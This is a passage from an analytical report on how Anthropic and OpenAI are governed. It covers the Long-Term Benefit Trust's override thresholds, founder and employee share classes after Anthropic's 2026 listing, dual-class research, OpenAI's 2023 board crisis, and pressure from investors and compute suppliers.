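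According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, one way to use the failsafe before November 2025 required 75% of the voting power, not counting Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The other required majorities of particular classes of stock, including the founders' and the preferred holders'. The 75% threshold later rose to 85%. Morley and colleagues explain that the requirement was designed to get stricter as Anthropic learned from experience and its technology became more powerful.

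Outside investors probably couldn't have used the 85% route by themselves, because any group with more than 15% of the votes could block it. Each of the seven founders owned about 2% of the company in September 2026, according to Infobae, so together they held about 14%. If the 85% threshold also excluded non-voting stock, and at least 7% of the company's shares were non-voting, the founders together could have blocked the investors. They would also have had a say in the class-by-class route. Before the listing, the failsafe therefore threatened the trust most when investors and founders both opposed the trust.

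The legal basis for the failsafe is hard to trace. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and other key contracts all had the same amendment procedures. But loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any power to dismantle it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. That charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary common stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes.

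### Class E and the final prospectus

Since the November 2026 listing, the founders' company has held 50.1% of the vote on general matters, so other stockholders can't form a supermajority without the founders. If the 85% rule still applied to that vote, the founders would need the support of about 70% of the other votes to overrule the trust.

That calculation may not describe the current rule, because the final prospectus gives Class T its own conditions for amendment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock has no economic rights and, according to Anthropic's October filing, votes only on "certain limited matters".

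Before that filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI says Class E votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

His claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The cover of the October filing says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which allows for exceptions, but it doesn't list what Class E votes on. That might include ending the trust, or only something narrower, such as changes to the employees' own rights.

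If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is much better protected against outside investors than against the people who run Anthropic. Suppose the founders wanted to launch a model and the trust's directors voted to delay it. Public stockholders who also wanted the launch could not remove the trust, but the founders could if they convinced enough employees.

It is hard to predict how those employees would vote. According to Mowshowitz, their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has given away most of their stock has less personal wealth at stake, but may still want a high share price so that the charity receives more. Employees may also understand a safety problem better than any investor. But they work for the founders, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave when its board fired Sam Altman.

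Mowshowitz writes that Class E stock expires when the founders' special share does. According to Libnanews, if the trust's Class T share still exists then, the trust will keep its right to elect most of the board. Stockholders could no longer count on the founders' bloc of votes, so the trust's position could become stronger than it is today.

Anthropic has also considered what would happen if the Class T stock ceased to exist or someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it. In the second case, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, Reuters reports. But directors decide how much weight to give the public benefit, so these provisions would be a weak substitute for directors who care about it.

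### Is the trust powerless?

Critics argued early on that the trust might be powerless because stockholders could abolish it if it did something they seriously disliked. The critics could not tell how easy that would be because the important agreements were private.

A supermajority vote is a much greater obstacle than this criticism suggests. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, stockholders lost $1.6 billion after allowing for the lower risk of an accident. That is 0.08% of the value of a $2 trillion company, or $8,000 for an investor with $10 million in shares. Few investors would try to rewrite the company's governance over such a loss, and the delay might end before they could organise a vote.

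They would have much more reason to act if the trust's directors stopped all new models for a year and the share price fell by 30%, because the same investor would lose $3 million. The failsafe is therefore more likely to matter in the extreme events for which Anthropic created the trust than to interfere with modest safety measures.

The designers reply that stockholders also need protection from the trustees. Morley and colleagues present the failsafe as such a safeguard, and Anthropic points out that people rarely get a design like this right on the first attempt. A few trustees who choose their own successors could become careless, or elect directors who badly misjudge both the company's interests and the public's. Without a failsafe, the remaining remedies would be persuasion, waiting for the trustees to replace one another, or a lawsuit over their duties.

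This is a good argument for having some way to correct the trustees, but it doesn't show that stockholders should do it. An override could require approval from a court or an attorney general, neither of which would have an investment to protect. OpenAI already has to notify California's attorney general before the Foundation gives up control. Requiring approval would make an override slower and give public officials more influence over a private company, which Anthropic's investors might have refused.

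The secrecy is harder to defend, because a supermajority requirement makes the trust's promises more credible only if outsiders know what the requirement is. loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust and voting agreements, because the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI models.

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

The strongest academic defence of an override is *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at the law school. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended.

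Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to give it a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The board and Unilever kept their disagreements mostly private for two decades. In 2021 the independent directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, despite Unilever's objections.

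Opponents organised boycotts, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, and Gioino estimates the loss in market value at $20 billion to $26 billion. In 2022 Unilever overruled the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later split off its ice cream business, so those directors could no longer cause it losses.

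The licensing decision clearly backfired on the independent directors. The cost to Unilever is less certain. It sold many other products, and many factors could have moved its share price over six months, so some of the fall may have been unrelated to ice cream.

Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, he returned, and several safety researchers eventually left. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's restructuring doesn't solve the problem, because its directors are not much more constrained than the old ones were. He doubts the current directors will do anything extreme, but thinks a structure has to work for decades, including under future directors. He would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreements if the arrangement made a stock market listing difficult.

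Fried prefers Anthropic's structure because a supermajority of its investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. He expects that the trustees, knowing this, will back down when investors strongly object. The trustees could still push the company in a certain direction, but "they can't go too far".

The Ben & Jerry's case provides only mixed support for this theory. Unilever turned out to have a way around the independent directors, but the directors still made their 2021 decision. They may not have expected Unilever to use it, whereas Anthropic's trustees know from the beginning that others can remove them. An explicit right to remove trustees might lead the two sides to negotiate before either does something drastic.

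Ben & Jerry's directors were also protecting social values that had little to do with whether the ice cream was safe to eat, whereas Anthropic's trust exists partly because the company's product could cause enormous harm. If a model were about to cause a disaster, trustees who backed down to satisfy investors would have failed at their main task. Fried's argument is more convincing when the trustees are wrong about the danger, but investors deciding whether to remove them might have no reliable way to tell if they are wrong.

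The comparison also rests on only three companies, since Gioino reports that no others have installed guardians who can override investors in a for-profit business. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, did not adopt the idea. Fried considers Anthropic's version untested and thinks other companies might copy it only if it works for 10 or 15 years. Even a successful trust, he says, can slow down a company in a fast-moving industry, because managers and investors need the agreement of another group.

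The founders' special share, which Anthropic proposed in September 2026 after the paper appeared, weakens one of the paper's main distinctions. Fried favours an override because it lets investors restrain the guardians. If using the override now requires the founders' support, public investors cannot restrain the trustees on their own, and the trustees have more reason to worry about losing the founders' confidence than about a fall in the share price.

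## Founder control and the stock market

Founders who sell stock to the public often want to keep control of the company. In the technology industry, they usually do this with supervoting shares, which give them more votes than their economic stake would. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock. Of all the companies that listed that year, 41% had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

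### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Its founder owns 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 90 million Class A shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 million votes out of 190 million, or 52.6%, but receives only 10% of any dividend.

The general formula is:

Founder's share of the votes = (votes per share × founder's stake) ÷ (votes per share × founder's stake + everyone else's stake)

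A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs just over one eleventh of the company's shares, about 9.1%, to have a majority of the votes. The last column of the table shows the founder's votes if the company then issues 25% more shares, all Class A.

| Founder's stake | Share of the votes | After the new shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 29.4% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
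| 13% | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| 36% | 84.9% | 80.2% |

The founder with 10% loses the voting majority when the company issues the new shares. The founder would also lose it by selling or giving away supervoting shares.

### One person in control

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga. Musk has 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. If each man's shares all carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, Zuckerberg would need about 13% of Meta's shares to have that much voting power, and Musk would need about 36% of SpaceX's.

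Neither company has a body charged with protecting its mission, and xAI had already dropped its status as a public benefit corporation. At each company, one man can decide how much profit to give up for safety. For example, Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year, and the other investors together could not replace the directors who allowed it.

He can also ignore investors who want more caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise such issues at Meta's annual meetings, and the company had pushed back. Meta might have resisted even without a controlling founder, since many boards oppose activists' proposals. But at an ordinary company, stockholders who agreed with the activists could have voted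 the directors out.

Founders of private AI developers have negotiated strong rights too. According to news reports in 2025, Mira Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines Lab counted for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. A supervoting share lets a founder choose directors, but this right would let Murati decide board matters even if every other director disagreed. Less is publicly known about Safe Superintelligence. When it launched in 2024, it said its business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure, but it did not say who would elect its board.

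### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. On 19 November 2026 they opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $95 by mid-afternoon, CBS News reported. It called the $81.3 billion sale a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. But the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put SpaceX's total at about $86 billion, which would leave Anthropic second. Underwriters often have an option to buy extra shares after a listing, so the two SpaceX figures may be from different dates.

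At $83 a share, $81.3 billion is about 980 million shares, or roughly 6% of the company. The seven co-founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, according to figures in Financial Express. That is roughly 10% of the company. Earlier investors, business partners and employees own most of the rest.

Even if every share had carried one vote, the buyers in the offering therefore couldn't by themselves have outvoted the founders. The founders had more to fear from the earlier investors and from whoever buys those investors' shares in the coming years.

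Ordinary supervoting shares would have given the founders little lasting protection. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-CEO to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With ten votes per share, the seven founders would have had just over half the votes. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and 17% of the votes.

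Anthropic instead created a single Class F share, which Founder LLC holds for the seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can keep a say in how the share is voted even after giving away 98% of their stock. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares separately, so for now they have about 55% of general votes if they all agree.

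### How the seven founders vote

Each member of Founder LLC has one vote, regardless of how many Anthropic shares they own. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct the Class F share on ordinary matters. Libnanews adds that some decisions have a higher threshold. The Amodeis have two votes between them, so they need support from at least two of the other five members: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, whom Anthropic describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

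This spreads power more widely than at Meta or SpaceX. If Dario Amodei wanted stockholders to approve a sale of the company and four of his colleagues objected, he would lose. But the seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they may disagree less often than seven unconnected people would.

If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share generally follows the Class A votes. If 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal and 30% oppose it, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30, so the Class A holders decide the result.

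A deadlock among the founders is the main exception to Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Deadlocks should be rare, because when all seven founders vote yes or no, one side must have at least four votes. A deadlock would require an abstention, a departure that left an even number of members, or one of the decisions with a higher threshold.

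### When the Class F share expires

The Class F share has no fixed end date. It starts to expire once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, or about 18 months in total, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it, according to Libnanews. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

The group could shrink to three members before then, and two of them could direct the share. If those two had each given away 80% of their stock, they would together own about 0.6% of the company but control a majority of its general votes.

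Mowshowitz expects the share to outlast the period that matters most, because Anthropic anticipates that enormously powerful AI will arrive long before most of its founders are likely to leave. On that view, the expiry rule would have little effect on who controls the company when it makes its most dangerous decisions.

Public stockholders won't gain quick control of the board even after the Class F share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, KSL reports. Companies once commonly used this structure, called a staggered board, to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year.

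At most companies with a staggered board, a hostile investor must win two annual elections to replace a majority of the directors. At Anthropic, an investor who won every seat open to ordinary stockholders would gain only three of the seven, as long as the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect the other four. If those three seats were in different staggered groups, winning them all would take three annual elections.

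### Partners without votes and an exempt board

Anthropic's business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on most matters. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and also compete with it. A partner gains or loses money with the share price like any other investor, but it can't vote for directors. If it sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert into Class A shares and the buyer can vote.

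Anthropic's charitable arm, the Public Benefit Fund, also holds Class N shares. It has roughly 847 million, or 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. If the fund held Class A shares instead, whoever ran it would control a large block of votes, and Anthropic's managers might be able to use charitable money to strengthen their own position.

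Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect a majority of the board, not because of the founders' votes. The trust was meant to check the company's leaders, but its power also exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei can therefore sit on the committee and help choose candidates for the board that oversees her brother. The founders' votes can then elect three of those candidates.

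The founders may also have some influence over the trust's seats. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, told DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that a founder-controlled board committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. He said the changes before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. But the trust needs all four seats to have a majority.

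### What Anthropic told buyers

*Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Several concern the company's own decisions. Anthropic told buyers that its structure could lead to choices that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A shares. NDTV Profit reports that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit.

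Anthropic warned that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders. Its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from stockholders) harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Stockholders might also find it hard to remove directors.

These warnings help protect Anthropic legally, because an investor who loses money when the company delays a model will struggle to claim that the risk wasn't disclosed. But they don't commit Anthropic to delaying anything, and the company also told buyers that it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds as much like a normal company as possible.

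Many investors seem to have paid little attention to governance. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a partner at the investment firm 1789 Capital, said of Anthropic's shares, "You have to own it." Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took a series of calls from investment managers before the listing and told DT Next that few of their questions were about governance. He expected the company to choose safety over money and thought this might put some investors off.

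Strong demand doesn't show that investors approve of the founders' control. They may have accepted it to own part of a fast-growing AI company, or doubted that it would ever harm them much.

### Protection from the market

The case for founder control is that a company can keep an expensive promise only if investors can't replace the people who made it. In the earlier example, a three-month delay to a model cost stockholders $1.6 billion on average. At an ordinary listed company, a hedge fund could buy shares, blame the directors for the loss and nominate replacements who would launch sooner. At Anthropic, the fund couldn't win any board seat that the founders wanted to keep.

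Takeovers are a more serious threat. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He says Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to control the platform. The directors of a public benefit corporation can consider who the buyer is. Founders who hold a majority of the votes can also block a merger that the board has approved.

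Anthropic needs this barrier less than most companies would. A merger normally requires the board's approval before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. Even without the Class F share, a buyer with every public stockholder's support would still have to persuade directors whom the trust could replace. Founder control adds the most protection if the trust fails, if the directors it elected make a mistake, or if investors try to use their power to override the trust.

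A majority of the votes protects Anthropic only from being outvoted by other stockholders. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their models' guardrails as they face competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions. Voting control wouldn't bring back a customer who had moved to one of those models.

### Accountability to a few people

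Critics object that founders with a permanent majority answer to nobody. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds, has long opposed voting control that exceeds an owner's financial stake. This year it wrote a letter expressing concern about Musk's control of SpaceX. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, told DT Next that CII would "wait and see" how Anthropic's structure worked, but that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

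The Los Angeles Times similarly wrote that public stockholders must have faith that seven people will always do the right thing for humanity. Its claim that they have "zero voice" is slightly overstated, given the rule for deadlocks, but stockholders can't correct the founders when most of the founders agree.

An ordinary stockholder vote might not protect the public much better, because investors may be more willing to remove a founder for being too cautious than for being reckless. But the Meta settlement shows that investors' interests and the public's can coincide. Investors who expect an unsafe product to lead to huge legal costs have a financial reason to demand changes, and a founder's voting majority lets managers ignore those investors too.

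Each founder owned about $20 billion of stock at the offer price and would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80% as pledged. They would still lose money if the share price fell, but would have less reason to worry about it. The pledge may therefore make them more willing to accept losses for the sake of safety. It also makes them more like the mission guardians whom Fried and Reiter criticise for neither being accountable to investors nor sharing their financial interests.

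Founder control also makes the mission depend on the judgment of particular people. If four of the seven founders concluded that Anthropic had to launch models faster to stay ahead of its rivals, they could elect three directors who agreed. The trust's directors could still outvote those three, as long as the trust kept all four of its seats. Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent group of directors who could stop a founder who changed his mind.

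CII's policy would not allow that safeguard either. CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* supports the principle of one share, one vote and opposes any mechanism that separates voting rights from economic ownership. The trust's share conflicts with this principle as clearly as the founders' share does, because it carries great power over the board and no economic stake. People who want a mission guardian have to accept some separation between votes and money, and explain why they trust trustees more than founders with that power.

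### Evidence from other companies

Research on dual-class companies, which have shares with different voting rights, mostly measures returns and executive turnover, not whether founders keep promises to the public. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's figures for technology listings going back to 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with dual-class stock returned roughly 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, and companies with a single class returned 2.4 points less.

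This doesn't mean that extra votes make a company perform better. Founders of the most promising companies have the most bargaining power when they list, so they may be more likely to get supervoting shares. Three years is also a short time to judge a founder who may stay in control for decades.

By contrast, *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a paper from CII's research arm, cites an earlier CII study in which companies with both dual-class stock and staggered boards underperformed stock market indices. The paper also cites evidence that large institutions invest less in dual-class companies than in otherwise similar ones. CII campaigns against these structures. Its study also covers companies that have both defences at once, whereas Anthropic is due to have them one after the other, because its staggered board begins only when the Class F share is gone.

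The working paper *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* studied 79 venture-backed companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with supervoting shares for the chief executive, and matched each with a similar company that had one class of stock. The median chief executive stayed for 6.6 years after the listing at the dual-class companies and 4.3 years at the others.

Most of this gap came from takeovers, which were much more common at the single-class companies and often ended the chief executive's job. Apart from takeovers, the study found no significant difference between the two groups in how often the board replaced the chief executive or the chief executive resigned. Both groups were more likely to change their chief executive after poor returns, however many votes the chief executive had.

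These results suggest that founder control does more to protect a company from takeover than to protect its chief executive from pressure to leave. This should reassure investors who fear being stuck with a poor manager. But extra votes may also protect a company's mission less than some people expect, because a chief executive whose safety decisions hurt returns might still be forced out. The sample is small, and Musk's 85% of the votes at SpaceX may give him far more security than a typical executive in the study had.

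Some reformers would let founders keep extra votes only for a limited time. Under a "sunset" clause, supervoting shares become ordinary shares after a set number of years or after an event such as the founder's departure. In the turnover study, dual-class companies already replaced their chief executives about as often as other companies did, so the main effect of a fixed date might be to make companies easier to buy.

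If Anthropic's Class F share expired on a fixed date, such as in 2033, a buyer could plan for that date even if AI was then at an especially dangerous stage. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem, but it also means the founders never have to ask other stockholders to renew their power. One alternative would be to hold a vote of Class A shares every seven years and let the founders keep control unless two-thirds voted against them. Investors could then remove founders who had lost the confidence of a large majority, while the high threshold would protect founders who had merely had a bad year.

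### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, but has since postponed it to 2027. It has not yet published a prospectus, so the terms could change before it sells any shares.

Under the company's current charter, public stockholders would have no vote on who joined the board, but Delaware law would generally give them a vote on a merger or a change to the charter.

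Anthropic's public stockholders can vote for three directors, but the founders have enough votes to decide who wins. OpenAI's public stockholders could help remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, but only as part of a two-thirds vote.

OpenAI would probably also count as a controlled company. But it has promised the attorneys general that only independent directors will serve on its nominating committee, so it could not use the exemption to put Altman there.

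## Pressure from capital, computing contracts and staff

Employees, lenders and suppliers rarely have enough votes to choose a company's directors. But each can withhold something the company needs, and directors may give in even when the law lets them refuse. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023, when it agreed to reinstate Sam Altman within five days of dismissing him.

### Five days at OpenAI

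The nonprofit's board then had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A simple majority could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat or a vote on the board. OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

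On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

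On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board's decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Staff still had no explanation for the decision. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and that sale was now in doubt.

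Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

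Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, though not at first as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. The sale of staff shares went ahead a few months after Altman's return, at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

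### Why the board gave way

On Tuesday the directors still had the legal powers they had used on Friday, but Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff had changed what the directors could achieve with those powers. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so if most of the staff had moved there, they would have built similar models at an ordinary company, under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

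Sutskever later gave sworn testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the testimony became public in November 2025. He recalled Toner telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This is a reasonable position for a charity's director if destroying the company would stop dangerous work, but much less so if the work would continue at Microsoft.

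Employees also had money at stake. An employee who owned $2 million of shares and expected them to lose 90% of their value if Altman and most of the staff left would have stood to lose $1.8 million. The pending sale offered a chance to turn some of those shares into cash within months. Signing the letter carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised everyone a job.

Some observers therefore concluded that financial interests had overridden a board meant to protect the lab's mission. TIME quotes the *New York Times*' verdict that "AI belongs to the capitalists now". On this view, explaining their decision better would have helped the directors little, because nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed stood to lose from it.

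Others blame the directors. Shear, whom they had chosen, wrote publicly that they had handled the process very badly. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It noted that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

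OpenAI never published the full review. Two of the three directors who received it had joined through the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to welcome a finding that he could stay.

Toner defended the decision in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors gave no warning because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them. Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but accepted that he had relied on second-hand knowledge.

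Toner's account explains why the directors kept their plans secret before Friday, but not why they told staff so little over the next four days. They may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect the executives who had complained. The directors probably lost the staff's support by saying so little, and Microsoft's offer and the share sale then made it very hard to win back. If they had given detailed reasons on Friday, some employees might still have signed the letter for the money, but it is hard to believe that more than 90% would have.

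An ordinary startup can also face a staff revolt if its board dismisses a popular founder. But its largest investors usually have seats on the board, so they will often have approved the dismissal, and they can reassure staff that the company still has money. OpenAI's investors had no part in the decision to dismiss Sam Altman and supported his return.

A stock market listing changes the pressure that staff shares put on a board, because employees no longer need the board to arrange a sale. They usually still have to wait for a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling, to end. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) counts about 23 dates or events that could release shares from Anthropic's lock-ups. A board decision is therefore less likely to cancel a single large payment to all staff.

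Staff can still lose money every day the share price falls. Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November 2026, about 15% below their first-day close, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). An employee with $2 million of shares would lose $300,000 in a fall of that size, which is enough to cause complaints but much less than the $1.8 million at stake in the OpenAI example.

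### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back, or renegotiate, if OpenAI did not restructure and remove the cap on their profits within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a further investment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

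OpenAI's directors could lawfully have kept the cap and accepted the smaller sum, but they would have had to replace the $20 billion that SoftBank could withhold. That was nearly as much as OpenAI's operating loss for 2025, which was $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes the accounts as reported but not officially filed.

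OpenAI completed the restructuring two months before SoftBank's deadline. Investors got the cap on their returns removed, but the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board. SoftBank still invested the full amount. It may have cared more about its share of the profits than about who chose the directors, or it may have concluded that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not accept further concessions to investors.

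The investors had good reason to ask for a refund if they didn't get uncapped shares. The price they paid was based on shares with no limit on profits, which are worth more than capped ones.

Ordinary startups also accept money in stages, but usually in return for progress the founders want anyway, such as finishing a product. OpenAI's investors instead wanted a charity to give up its claim on the largest profits. Because investors can ask for a new concession in every funding round and need to win each one only once, a company that needs outside money every year may have to defend its structure every year.

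### Suppliers who also invest

An AI developer's largest expense is usually computing power, and the companies that sell it often own part of the developer. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft.

Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon has chosen to keep its ownership capped for now.

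In November 2025, Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia pledged up to $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. In the same announcement, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, some of it running on Nvidia's chips. By then, Microsoft had backed OpenAI with $13.75 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon and Nvidia would invest in it too.

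| Supplier | Position in Anthropic | Position in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, non-voting, plus convertible notes | Up to $50bn agreed in 2026, most of it subject to conditions |
| Google | 13.7%, non-voting | No known stake, but sells it computing |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn pledged in 2025 | 27% at the restructuring |
| Nvidia | Up to $10bn pledged in 2025 | $30bn agreed in 2026 |

Anthropic's computing suppliers have more influence than their voting rights alone give them. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. But it has agreed to lend or invest up to $15 billion, which it releases in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their own customers, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through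 them.

If Amazon wanted Anthropic to launch a model on schedule and Anthropic's board delayed it, Amazon couldn't replace a director, but it could offer worse terms on the next contract or promote a competitor's model to its customers without breaking any existing agreement. Anthropic warned investors that the incentives of its three cloud suppliers "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

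An investor that also sells computing to a lab might not want the lab to launch a model sooner. A delay could reduce the value of Google's shares in Anthropic, but it would also help Google's own Gemini models. Google would receive its minimum payments for computing either way.

The suppliers also depend on the developers. Contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly made up more than half of a $2 trillion backlog of orders at the major cloud companies. Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) attributes this to a news report that Reuters could not immediately verify. A supplier that badly damaged Anthropic would therefore hurt its own orders as well as its investment. Some contracts also protect Anthropic. For example, Broadcom leases it equipment built around Google's chips and can't cancel those leases unless there is a default.

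Most startups rent computing from the same few companies, and some receive free cloud credits from them. But startups usually pay only for what they use and can switch suppliers. They rarely commit to buying a minimum amount for ten years from a company that is also their investor, distributor and competitor.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

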